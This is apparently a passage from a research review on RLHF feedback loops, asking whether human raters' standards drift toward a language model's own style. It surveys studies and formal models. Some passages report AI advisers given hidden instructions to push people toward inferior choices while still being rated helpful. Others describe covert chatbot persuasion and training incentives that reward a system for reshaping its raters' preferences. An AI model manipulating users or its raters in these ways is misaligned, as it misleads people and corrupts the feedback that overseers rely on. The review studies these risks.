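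Suppose the destination is ten moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 10 = 40. Path A goes three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin. Path B goes three moves straight toward the destination.

| | Points on the path | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 + (50 − 13) = 35 | 5 |
| Path B | −3 | −3 + (50 − 7) = 40 | 0 |

Partial return favors A by 1 point, and regret favors B by 5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person judging by partial return chooses A 73% of the time, and one judging by regret chooses B more than 99% of the time. The two people have the same goal and know the same facts. An algorithm that assumes people judge by partial return would wrongly infer from the second person's choice that they dislike coins.

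The researchers first displayed one of the two quantities beside each path without telling people to use it. They compared 39 people who saw partial returns and 43 who saw regrets with 42 who saw neither. People's choices shifted toward whichever quantity they saw. Next, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the quantities, with ten people in each group, and choices again shifted toward the quantity taught. In a different game, people trained in partial return kept using it. Training in regret made no difference there, perhaps because calculating it was tiring, or because untrained people already judged largely by regret.

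Changing only the question had smaller effects. The control group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and moved slightly but significantly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one question moved people significantly toward a formula that the researchers weren't aiming for.

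The significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. They treat each choice as a separate observation, but choices by the same person tend to be alike, and most of the experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. The strongest result is for the displayed numbers, which were tested with the largest groups. It implies that a reward model's score on the screen might influence chatbot raters even if nobody asked them to consider it.

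The designers, rather than the vehicle, changed the participants' choices, so this influence isn't endogenous feedback. The result still shows that choices can change a lot while the goal stays fixed. But the goal was fixed because the researchers had taught everyone the scores, just as Go players know from the rules that they are trying to win. Chatbot raters have no such scoring table. If they spent months answering a question about "better decision-making", they might come to care more about how an answer was reasoned and less about whether it helped. An experiment can't detect that change if everyone in it already knows the right goal.

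### Hidden persuasion and political views

Outside the laboratory, weeks of exposure can have very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

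Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect may not differ from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce that error.

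The two effects aren't a fair comparison of covert and open argument, because the amount of exposure was so different. Someone who rarely asks a chatbot about economic policy would have seen few covert arguments in eight weeks, while the open conversation was entirely about that topic. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. But Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens in ordinary use, where people can avoid a persuasive conversation, so the limited exposure to covert arguments is part of the finding.

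Hidden influence can be strong when people have asked for advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people decisions about money or personal problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones. People rated the options, consulted an AI adviser and rated them again. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option.

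Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the published study, reports that the hidden instruction raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8 times compared with a neutral adviser. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of the people these advisers misled still called them helpful.

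That last figure bears directly on preference learning, because many raters are asked to judge whether a response is "helpful". A reward model trained on those judgments would give the misleading advisers high scores. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a similar problem across experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it did.

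These studies also give the best evidence on how long the effects last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that an AI arguing on their side increased that confidence. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the belief a chatbot had promoted.

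All of these people had stopped hearing the argument, whereas a rater who returns to the same model's output every working day is exposed again before the effect can fade. Suppose exposure shifts a rater's standard by one unit a month, and 40% of any shift survives each following month. After many months of steady work, the total shift approaches 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …, or about 1.67 units. It would fall to 0.67 units after a month away and 0.27 after two. This assumes that shifts in a rater's standard fade as shifts in political opinion do, which nobody measured in these experiments.

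### Whether standards of quality are easier to move

Political opinions are probably hard to change, because people have often held them for years, share them with friends and have heard the opposing arguments. Few people are as committed to a preference for short paragraphs over bullet points. A rater who sees a new kind of answer may have no settled standard for it and may adopt one from what the model usually produces. Glickman and Sharot's participants were similarly unsure about faces they had seen for half a second.

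The amount of exposure also matters. A chatbot gives an opinion on economic policy only when somebody raises the subject, but every answer has a length, a tone and a layout, so someone who rates several thousand answers sees several thousand examples of the model's style. Raters can also reject an argument for a tax, whereas a numbered list comes with no argument for its format that they could dispute.

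There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect on raters. They can test some qualities of each answer directly, such as whether they can understand it, while most people can't check what an economic policy would do. Raters may also have written guidelines and colleagues who disagree with them. And the covert chatbot was meant to change minds in one direction, whereas a model's style isn't, and people may grow tired of it. A rater who has read a thousand answers with headings might start to prefer the one without. Her feedback would still be endogenous, but training on it would push the model away from its habits instead of reinforcing them.

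These arguments don't settle which effect is larger, partly because "quality" covers such different judgments. A rater who can check a sum can rely on that check when a model keeps getting it wrong. But Vicente and Matute's participants followed the AI on about a third of the problem samples, even though they knew the rule and could see the cells. Raters have no such rule for judging tone or elegance, so those judgments should, if anything, be easier to change.

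None of these experiments measured whether reading an AI's writing changed people's preferences between texts. A direct test would first have people choose between fixed pairs of answers. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to spend a few weeks reading a model's answers in one of two styles, on the same topics and equally accurate. Afterward, everyone would judge the original pairs again, mixed with new pairs they couldn't judge from memory, and once more after a month without the model.

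Half of the people in each group should only read during those weeks, while the other half also grade what they read. Comparing them would separate the effect of exposure from criteria drift, which comes from grading. Some of the pairs should also have an outside check of quality, such as whether readers who follow the instructions complete a task. If people's choices shifted toward the familiar style even where it worked worse, greater skill at judging couldn't explain the change.

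The number of people such an experiment needs depends on which existing result is closer to the effect being studied. Researchers would need about 75 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the Stable Diffusion portraits. They would need more than 13,000 to have the same chance of detecting an effect as small as that of eight weeks of covert political argument.

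## Studies of people who rate language models

People who grade a language model's outputs often change their criteria while they are grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this *criteria drift*. Later studies found it too, but none measured how much of it depends on the particular model or whether it lasts beyond a single session.

### Criteria that change during grading

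Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a model's outputs automatically. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, such as a limit on length. The developer edits the list, and the tool writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for another language model. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the checks that catch many of the bad outputs and reject few of the good ones.

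Nine practitioners who use language models in their companies' products tried the tool in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. Nearly all of them worked on a prompt for extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, although they would have had to restart the process. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for instance, first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. An output with four proper nouns and one common noun would have failed under the first rule but passed under the second.

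Criteria written in advance failed partly because the participants could not foresee every kind of error, and partly because some rules turned out to be ambiguous. Everyone had a rule against hashtags, but when a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the output to leave Nike out and another wanted it listed without the hash sign. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Grading a few outputs before writing any criteria helped, but the two participants who did so still revised their criteria afterward.

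Not all of this is endogenous feedback. Someone who adds a criterion for an unforeseen error would probably have called it an error all along. Relaxing "all" to "most" is closer to endogenous feedback, because participants would have had no reason to relax the rule if the model had extracted only proper nouns. To confirm that the model caused the change, the team would have needed a second group grading a different model's outputs. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers also adjust their grading rubrics as they discover what students commonly get wrong, so criteria drift doesn't require an AI system.

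One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that it was bad. Labels can therefore look stable after the rater's standard has changed.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have let the criteria settle, since people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. Criteria did settle quickly in a more recent study, *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), but software had written them. The study presents Attune, a system designed in response to criteria drift. Attune has a language model compare pairs of records, such as student essays or patient notes, and derives criteria and scoring rules from the model's stated reasons. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation each used it for 35 to 40 minutes. They made a few additions and deletions near the start and rarely looked at the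 criteria again. One liked having criteria based on the actual essays, because without them "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays".

Some participants tested the list by adding a criterion of their own. When no record met it, they took this as a sign that Attune's list was complete, although it showed only that their addition made no difference to these records. In a separate test on simulated patients, Attune's scores from the starting prompt matched the clinicians' exactly only 60% of the time. The fault may lie in how Attune combined the criteria, so participants may still have been right to accept the criteria themselves so quickly. Chopra and colleagues also warn that the model's stated reasons may not be what drove its judgments. They did not collect the experts' own criteria beforehand, so it is unclear whether the experts recognized their own standards in the list or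 adopted Attune's.

### Refinement or fitting to the outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, did collect criteria before participants saw model outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had received dietary advice or tutoring. For each of three tasks, participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about 15 minutes reading three answers, each generated by a different model in August 2024, and revising or adding to their criteria.

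Some of the later criteria corrected the models. After one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. She presumably held that view already and had not thought to write it down.

Other criteria copied features of the models' answers. After one answer opened with a verdict on a breakfast cereal, a dietitian required answers to say "right away" whether a product was ideal. The experts wrote no criteria about visual layout before they saw any answers. Afterward, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8, including a request for a bulleted list. The invented rater in the tablecloth example changed in a similar way, but over months rather than minutes.

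The interviewers may have contributed to this pattern by asking, before they showed the answers, what information an answer should include, which invites criteria about content. But they asked the lay participants the same question, and those participants mentioned layout from the start. The experts may have started with nutrition and algebra because those were their specialties, and turned to presentation when they had little left to add.

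Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are real criteria drift or something like overfitting, in which a machine learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Their study can't settle this, because everyone working on a task saw the same three answers. If researchers gave half of the experts answers with bullet points and half answers without them, and only the first half asked for bullets, the criterion would have come from the outputs. It could still be a good criterion, but finding out would require an outside check, such as whether patients follow bulleted advice more accurately.

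### Ratings without a settled preference

Raters may also change their answers because they never had a firm preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, arrange ratings on a spectrum by how much they reveal about what a person values. At the bottom are *non-attitudes*, answers people give only because somebody asked. *Constructed preferences* are judgments people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. *Genuine preferences* hold up over time and when the question is reworded. The team classifies confused or careless ratings separately, as *measurement artifacts*. The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same survey question months apart.

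A researcher can place a rating on the spectrum by repeating the item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers or comparing it with related items. These checks detect unstable answers, but not a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which someone rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

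The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common each type is among ratings in general. The classification also depended on their own view of whether the content gave anyone a reason for a preference. They matched the prompt, response and model but not the rest of the conversation, which could affect how suitable a response seems.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. To measure each person's inconsistency, the team grouped the prompts by theme and calculated

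inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings.

A value well below 1 means that the person gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and changed mean ratings by more than 13 points.

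The second figure, 13.19 points, overstates the effect of filtering. It is the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The reversals come from simulations that repeatedly drew five annotators, as a small rating project might. Using only the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, but using only the less consistent half reversed 11. Some reversals may therefore come from using a smaller pool, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

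The more consistent half isn't necessarily right either. Someone who rates a mild question about privacy 10 and a guide to stalking 95 would count as inconsistent on privacy, but they may only be responding to the difference between the two.

Constructed preferences are probably easier for a model to influence, because it can affect which considerations come to mind. Suppose a rater has no settled view on whether answers should be short or thorough. She thinks of brevity first 70% of the time and picks A, the plainer answer. The rest of the time she thinks of thoroughness first and picks B. If months of reading long answers make her think of brevity first only 40% of the time, she will pick A 40% of the time, the same shift as in the earlier example of pooled labels, even though she never decided that thoroughness matters more. A rater who had already decided that short answers are better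 would be less affected. By the same reasoning, a constructed preference might shift back when a rater reads something else.

Inconsistency alone is not evidence that raters have learned their standards from the model. The table shows how often three hypothetical raters would give the same answer both times if they judged similar pairs before and after months of work, and each judgment were independent of the last.

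| Rater | Chooses A before | Chooses A after | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a steady leaning | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Has changed her standard | 70% | 40% | 46% |

With 20 repeated pairs, the standard error of these agreement rates is about 11 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the raters reliably. The direction of the change is more informative, since only the third rater moves toward B. Even then, researchers would need to compare these raters with others who had not read the model's outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators were more lenient than consistent ones, but this is a difference between people, not evidence that anyone had changed.

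### Fatigue, strain and learned standards

Tired raters can become less reliable within an hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks people who each labeled 200 images of known objects. One was nearly perfect for most of the session, did worse in the second half and then partly recovered. In Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues' (2026) *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three people labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement declined over eight batches, and two of them began giving the same label many times in a row, as if labeling automatically. Neither group was judging a model's outputs, so neither could have learned a new standard from a model.

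Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider longer-lasting strain. They suggest that raters who spend months with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. The strain could come from the preference work itself, when prompts concern abuse or self-harm, or from content moderation that the same workers do for the same contractor.

One of their main predictions is that raters' preference for validating answers grows as they read more distressing content. A learned standard could produce the same trend, because raters who have read more distressing prompts have usually read more of the model's answers too. But strain should matter most for prompts about grief or loneliness, whereas a learned taste for headings should also affect ratings of advice about tablecloths. The table shows the results one would expect if the same raters judged old pairs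 again.

| | Fatigue | Strain | Learned standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with | Time since the last break | Distressing content and poor working conditions | Amount of the model's output read |
| After a few days off | Mostly gone | May persist | Mostly remains |
| Affects | Difficult or tedious items | Emotional topics above all | Any answer with the model's habits |

The patterns can overlap. A tired rater might save effort by always choosing the longer answer, which would look like a learned preference for length until she rested. The experiments on training people to express preferences showed that new instructions can also change people's choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore recommend checking whether shifts coincide with new rubrics, contractor policies or model versions. A new model version is the hardest of these to interpret, because it changes both the answers that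 raters compare and what they are learning from.

Companies often check quality by measuring how well raters agree with each other, but this misses any change that they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how much shared conditions can matter with a standard formula from survey statistics. If raters work in groups of n and their judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of raters has to be divided by

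1 + (n − 1)ρ

to find how many independent raters would be equally informative. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are worth about 48. The correlation is an assumption, since nobody has measured it among raters of language models. Teams that read the same model's output all day would be correlated for that reason too.

### Evidence from repeated training rounds

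Developers who collect preferences in many rounds already have some of the data needed to detect changes in raters' standards. Their published reports don't establish whether standards changed, because the responses being compared usually change along with the raters.

Suppose an early model produces two answers that a rater would score at 2 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks the better one 88% of the time. A later model produces answers that she would score at 4 and 3.8, and she picks the better one only 55% of the time. Her choices look much less decisive, but her standard hasn't changed, because she would still pick the better answer 88% of the time if she saw the early pair again.

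Developers often deliberately make later comparisons harder. Bai and colleagues retrained their models partly to obtain comparisons between high-scoring answers, where their reward model had little data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta made prompts more complex as the model improved and left pairs that annotators had rated as similar out of the training data. If an annotator's preference on some kind of pair weakened over time, those pairs would be dropped, and the training data would not show the change.

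*Llama 2* also reports that the project added annotators and collected more multi-turn conversations over time, and that annotators became more familiar with the task and worked faster. The rise in near-equal ratings could therefore reflect better answers, new annotators, greater experience or a changed standard.

Nie and colleagues provide the most suggestive figures. Reward models trained on earlier batches of their chat data predicted only 55–60% of annotators' choices in later batches of static conversations and 50–55% in interactive ones, where guessing would get 50% in either case. They conclude that each batch captured relatively distinct preferences. The annotators' standards could have kept changing, but new model versions could also have differed in ways that the old reward model had not been trained to score.

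Their other results show no sign of a reversal. Training on new batches did not noticeably improve predictions for the old ones, but it did not make them worse either. If annotators had come to prefer what they used to reject, the new data should have made the reward model worse at predicting their old choices. This is weak evidence against a reversal, because a large reward model can fit conflicting preferences when they come from different conversations.

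### The same raters on the same items

I found no study that follows the same raters on the same model outputs over months. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely rates an output twice in widely used preference datasets.

In the closest test, which lasted three days, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called one response only slightly better, their second choice was often inconsistent with the first, so the team tested its models only on pairs with a strong preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also repeated pairs after a delay and reversed the order of the responses, but asked annotators how similar the responses were, not which was better.

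*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) has the longest gap between ratings. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven narrative functions, then repeated the task months later. The divisions fell in much the same places, but many of the labels changed in all three myths. They changed in a pattern, with much the same sequence of functions starting one step earlier or later.

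This evidence comes from a single reader, and the texts were not a model's outputs. But it shows that careful people can change their labels systematically over months without any model to learn from. A study of raters over that length of time would therefore need a comparison group, because a change among exposed raters would be weak evidence by itself that the model caused it.

### AI text outside work

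Such a comparison group is increasingly hard to find, because raters also read AI text in their own time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Six of the ten experts in Szymanski and colleagues' study had already used tools such as ChatGPT, so even the criteria they wrote in advance may have been influenced by a model.

Private use also makes exogenous and endogenous feedback harder to distinguish. Suppose a rater learns to like headings from ChatGPT and then judges another company's model. Her feedback on that model is exogenous, because a different system changed her standard. But if both models use headings, the second company will reward the habit just as if she had learned it from that company's own model.

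Wide exposure can also make people value a feature less. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) examines 124,000 reviews for ICLR, a major machine learning conference. At first, human reviewers tended to give higher scores to papers with more complex nontechnical vocabulary, but the coefficient for this relationship later fell from 0.142 to −0.015. The coefficient hardly changed, from 0.080 to 0.082, for an AI rater that judged papers from every year with the same prompt. If changes in the papers had caused the decline, the AI rater's coefficient should have fallen too.

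The study's explanation is that reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate wording once it became easy to produce, presumably because language models could supply it. Raters might likewise tire of a chatbot's polish, but their task is different. Peer reviewers are trying to identify good research, and fluent prose is a poor guide to it if anyone can generate it, whereas a rater may reasonably value clear writing in a chatbot's answer however easily it was produced. The reviewers also changed from year to year, so newcomers with different tastes could account for some of the decline.

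## Formal models of feedback that the model can change

Researchers still have to use mathematical models to study what a closed loop would do in the long run. Even in a very simple model, a system and its raters can drift far from a sound standard while the ratings stay the same.

### A rater who moves toward the output

Suppose that answers differ only in how much structure they have, and that one particular amount serves readers best. Call this the sound standard and place it at 0. A rater's own standard lies at a distance d from it. In each round, the developer trains the system on her judgments, but the output lands slightly beyond what she wanted, at d + b. The error b could arise because the reward model overrates headings a little and optimization exploits this. The rater then reads the output and moves a fraction a of the way toward it. The output is b away from her, so her new distance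 from the sound standard is

d + ab.

The table follows a rater who starts at 0, with a = 0.2 and b = 1.

| Round | Output she reads | Her standard afterward | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

If the rater scores answers by how close they come to her standard, the developer gets the same approval in round 10 as in round 1. Approval depends only on the gap between her standard and the output, and the two have moved together, so the developer can't detect the shift from approval alone. Before round 1, she would have found the last output 2.8 units too structured.

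These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *a* for raters. In Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment, people took on roughly 8% of a program's bias. If *a* were 0.08, *d* would reach 0.8 after ten rounds.

The steady growth also depends on the error always being in the same direction. If b were +1 or −1 at random in each round, the shifts would partly cancel, and after ten rounds d would typically be about 0.6 from the sound standard instead of 2. If raters grew tired of the system's habits, a would be negative. With a at −0.2, the rater's growing dislike of structure would cancel the system's error after five rounds and then push the output to the other side of the sound standard.

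Now add an outside check, such as washing the tablecloth, that removes a fraction c of d in each round. The new distance is (1 − c)d + ab. It settles where the check removes as much as the system adds, at

d = ab / c.

With c at 0.1, d settles at 2, and with c at 0.4 it settles at 0.5. The weaker check works slowly. After ten rounds with c at 0.1, d is 1.3, while without any check it is 2 and never stops growing.

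In the final case, the system learns from winning instead of from ratings, so its output stays at 0 whatever the rater thinks. She still moves a fifth of the way toward it each round, which now multiplies d by 0.8. If she starts at a distance of 1, she is at about 0.11 after ten rounds. She gets closer to 0 because she is open to influence, which led her astray in the closed loop. A more impressionable rater, with a = 0.5, would end up at 0.001 here but would drift by 5 in the closed loop.

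### One-way influence and the closed loop

Professional Go resembles the version in which the system learns from winning. Leela Zero and KataGo learned which moves to play from the results of games against themselves. Professionals changed their openings to match the engines', but developers didn't train the next engine on which moves the professionals liked. For example, AlphaGo didn't play the early 3-3 invasion more often because Ke Jie had taken it up.

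Engines make mistakes too, so their output may differ slightly from the sound standard. Players who keep learning from an engine would eventually share its error, but the error would not grow, because the players' beliefs would not affect the engine.

The main reason to be careful with the analogy is that in RLHF the rater's choices go back into the system. Game records are good evidence that experts move toward a strong system's output, which is a claim about *a*, but they contain no example of the system then moving toward the experts. Raters also lack the outside check that gave players a good reason to move toward the system's output.

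Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe in one formula how people and an AI influence each other. In their model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity, and each makes a new, noisy measurement every round. The people report their beliefs to the AI, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. Everyone then combines the broadcast with their own measurements. The people treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from beliefs that include the double counting.

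Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's reported belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies their earlier confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never converges to the truth if this product is above 1. Confidence in old evidence then grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate and soon have almost no influence. If the product is at most 1, the group does converge to the truth. With 100 people, the threshold is easy to cross, because weights just over 0.1 in both directions are enough. For an engine trained by self-play, λ₁ is zero, so the product is zero however much players trust the engine.

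The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it counts any value that isn't exactly right as "false". If 100 people's first measurements are independent and the group settles on roughly their average, the error will typically be about a tenth as large as that of a single measurement. A large shared error requires some source of bias, such as the b in the simpler model. The theorem also assumes that a true value exists, which is doubtful for questions of taste.

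Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a collection of about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. They measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three version changes they could examine. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed toward a loss of diversity after updates, but only two did so clearly. Users may also have brought different tasks to a new version, and the team calls the evidence preliminary.

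### When users select the training data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents the published model closest to the simple model. A system generates several candidates, users pick one, and the developer trains the next version on the picks. Users pick a candidate with probability proportional to exp(τr), where r measures how well the candidate matches their current preferences and τ measures how sharply they discriminate between candidates. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Users' preferences then move a fraction β of the way toward the average output of the new version.

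Suppose there are only two styles, structured and plain. At the start, 55% of the system's answers are structured, and users give structured answers a reward of 0.55 and plain ones 0.45. The table compares users whose preferences never change with users whose preferences move a fifth of the way toward the system's output in each round, using a large number of candidates and τ = 5.

| Round | Structured answers, fixed preferences | Structured answers, moving preferences | Reward gap, moving preferences |
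|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 77% | 81% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 85% | 93% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 90% | 99% | 0.49 |

Plain answers disappear whether users' preferences are fixed or moving, because repeated selection compounds a small lead. Users with fixed preferences would still pick a plain answer 38% of the time if offered one answer in each style, but after four rounds, users with moving preferences would pick it only 8% of the time. If the plain style had started slightly ahead on both counts, it would have won instead, and users would have been just as content.

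Wei and colleagues prove that any option can lock in like this if it starts with a large enough advantage, and that mixing enough fixed reference data into every round leads to the same outcome wherever the system and its users began. With τ at 5, the value in the main experiments, the proof requires that user-selected examples make up no more than about one in ten billion. Even if users chose almost at random, the limit would be one in six. A larger share may still lead to a single outcome, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an experiment with an image generator, the mix of ten kinds of picture stayed close to even over 20 rounds when 10% of the training data came from users' picks.

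Without reference data, the share of airplanes in the same generator's output rose from about 10% to more than 95%. This is weak evidence about the effect of changing preferences, because the simulated users wanted only airplanes from the start and their preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the output in each round. The generator would have come to produce mostly airplanes even if those preferences had been fixed.

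Reference data protect variety but not the users' original standard. At the single outcome, users' preferences exactly match the system's average output and don't depend on their starting preferences. Whether that is good depends on who chose the reference data and how well they chose.

### Stable predictions and optimal ones

A reward model's predictions can change the choices they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions of this kind in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They define a predictor's *performative risk* as its average error on the data that appear once people act on its predictions.

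A predictor can be good in two senses. A *performatively stable* predictor is the best possible for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data would return the same predictor. A *performatively optimal* predictor has the lowest performative risk, which takes into account each predictor's own effect on the data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic works for an invented reward model that predicts whether raters will approve an answer. Before any influence, raters approve 70% of answers with headings and 30% of those without, which is 20 points either side of an even split. If the reward model predicts approval rates θ points either side of 50%, developers use it to train the system, and raters' approval shifts by a further 0.2θ in the same direction. Writing μ for the original 20 points and ε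 for the strength of the influence, 0.2, the two solutions are

stable: θ = μ / (1 − ε) = 25 points

optimal: θ = μ / (1 − 2ε) = 33.3 points.

The developer who retrains after every round reaches the stable point quickly. For answers with headings, the predictions go from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and so on toward 75%. At 75%, the prediction matches the raters' approval rate exactly, so the reward model looks perfectly calibrated, and its data don't show that the approval rate used to be 70%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that *performative stability* amounts to this, because the data a stable predictor generates can't show that another predictor would have been better.

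The optimal reward model predicts 83.3% approval for headings but gets 76.7%, an error of almost seven percentage points. Its average squared error is still lower than the other solution's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction pushes raters closer to unanimity and makes them easier to predict. Minimizing performative risk thus rewards a predictor for changing raters' preferences. Neither solution is closer to what raters wanted at the beginning or shows whether headings help anyone.

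Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitably well-behaved measures of error, stable and optimal predictors lie close together when the data respond only slightly to the predictor. They also give conditions under which retraining converges. If people react strongly enough against a prediction, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. Similarly, if raters turned against any style as soon as it became common, a developer who retrained on their ratings would keep switching styles. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining does converge, but to the predictor with the highest performative risk.

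This framework assumes that the same predictor always produces the same data, no matter when it is deployed. That assumption fits raters badly, because a rater who has spent a year reading structured answers will react to a new system differently from someone in her first week. In the simple model, the drifting rater has no stable point without an outside check, because each round starts from wherever the previous one left her.

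### Drift as a side effect and influence that training rewards

In the simple model, training does not reward the system for changing the rater, because it does not take later ratings into account. The drift is a side effect of the system and the rater adjusting to each other. Training would reward influence only if it made outputs more likely *because* they change the rater's later judgments.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) makes a similar distinction for systems that recommend content. A recommender that has to predict clicks can do better by learning what users like or by making users more predictable. The paper calls an incentive hidden when the system doesn't act on it, and warns that changing the training method can reveal it. This could happen in RLHF without anyone intending it. Suppose a company runs several versions of a chatbot for six months each,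 with separate groups of raters, and keeps the version with the highest ratings at the end. Each training step optimizes only for current ratings, but the company's final choice favors versions that have made their raters easier to please.

The two cases would look alike at first, since ratings stay high in both. With more training, *a* stays roughly the same and depends on the rater if drift is a side effect. If training rewards influence, it favors the outputs that influence raters most, so *a* should grow as the system improves.

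Carroll and colleagues show how this reward can arise by accident. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task by its possible situations, the actions available, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and a single reward function. Their version, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has a separate reward function for each cognitive state the person might be in. The system's actions affect the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world, so a person who judges an action bad on Monday can judge the same action good by Friday.

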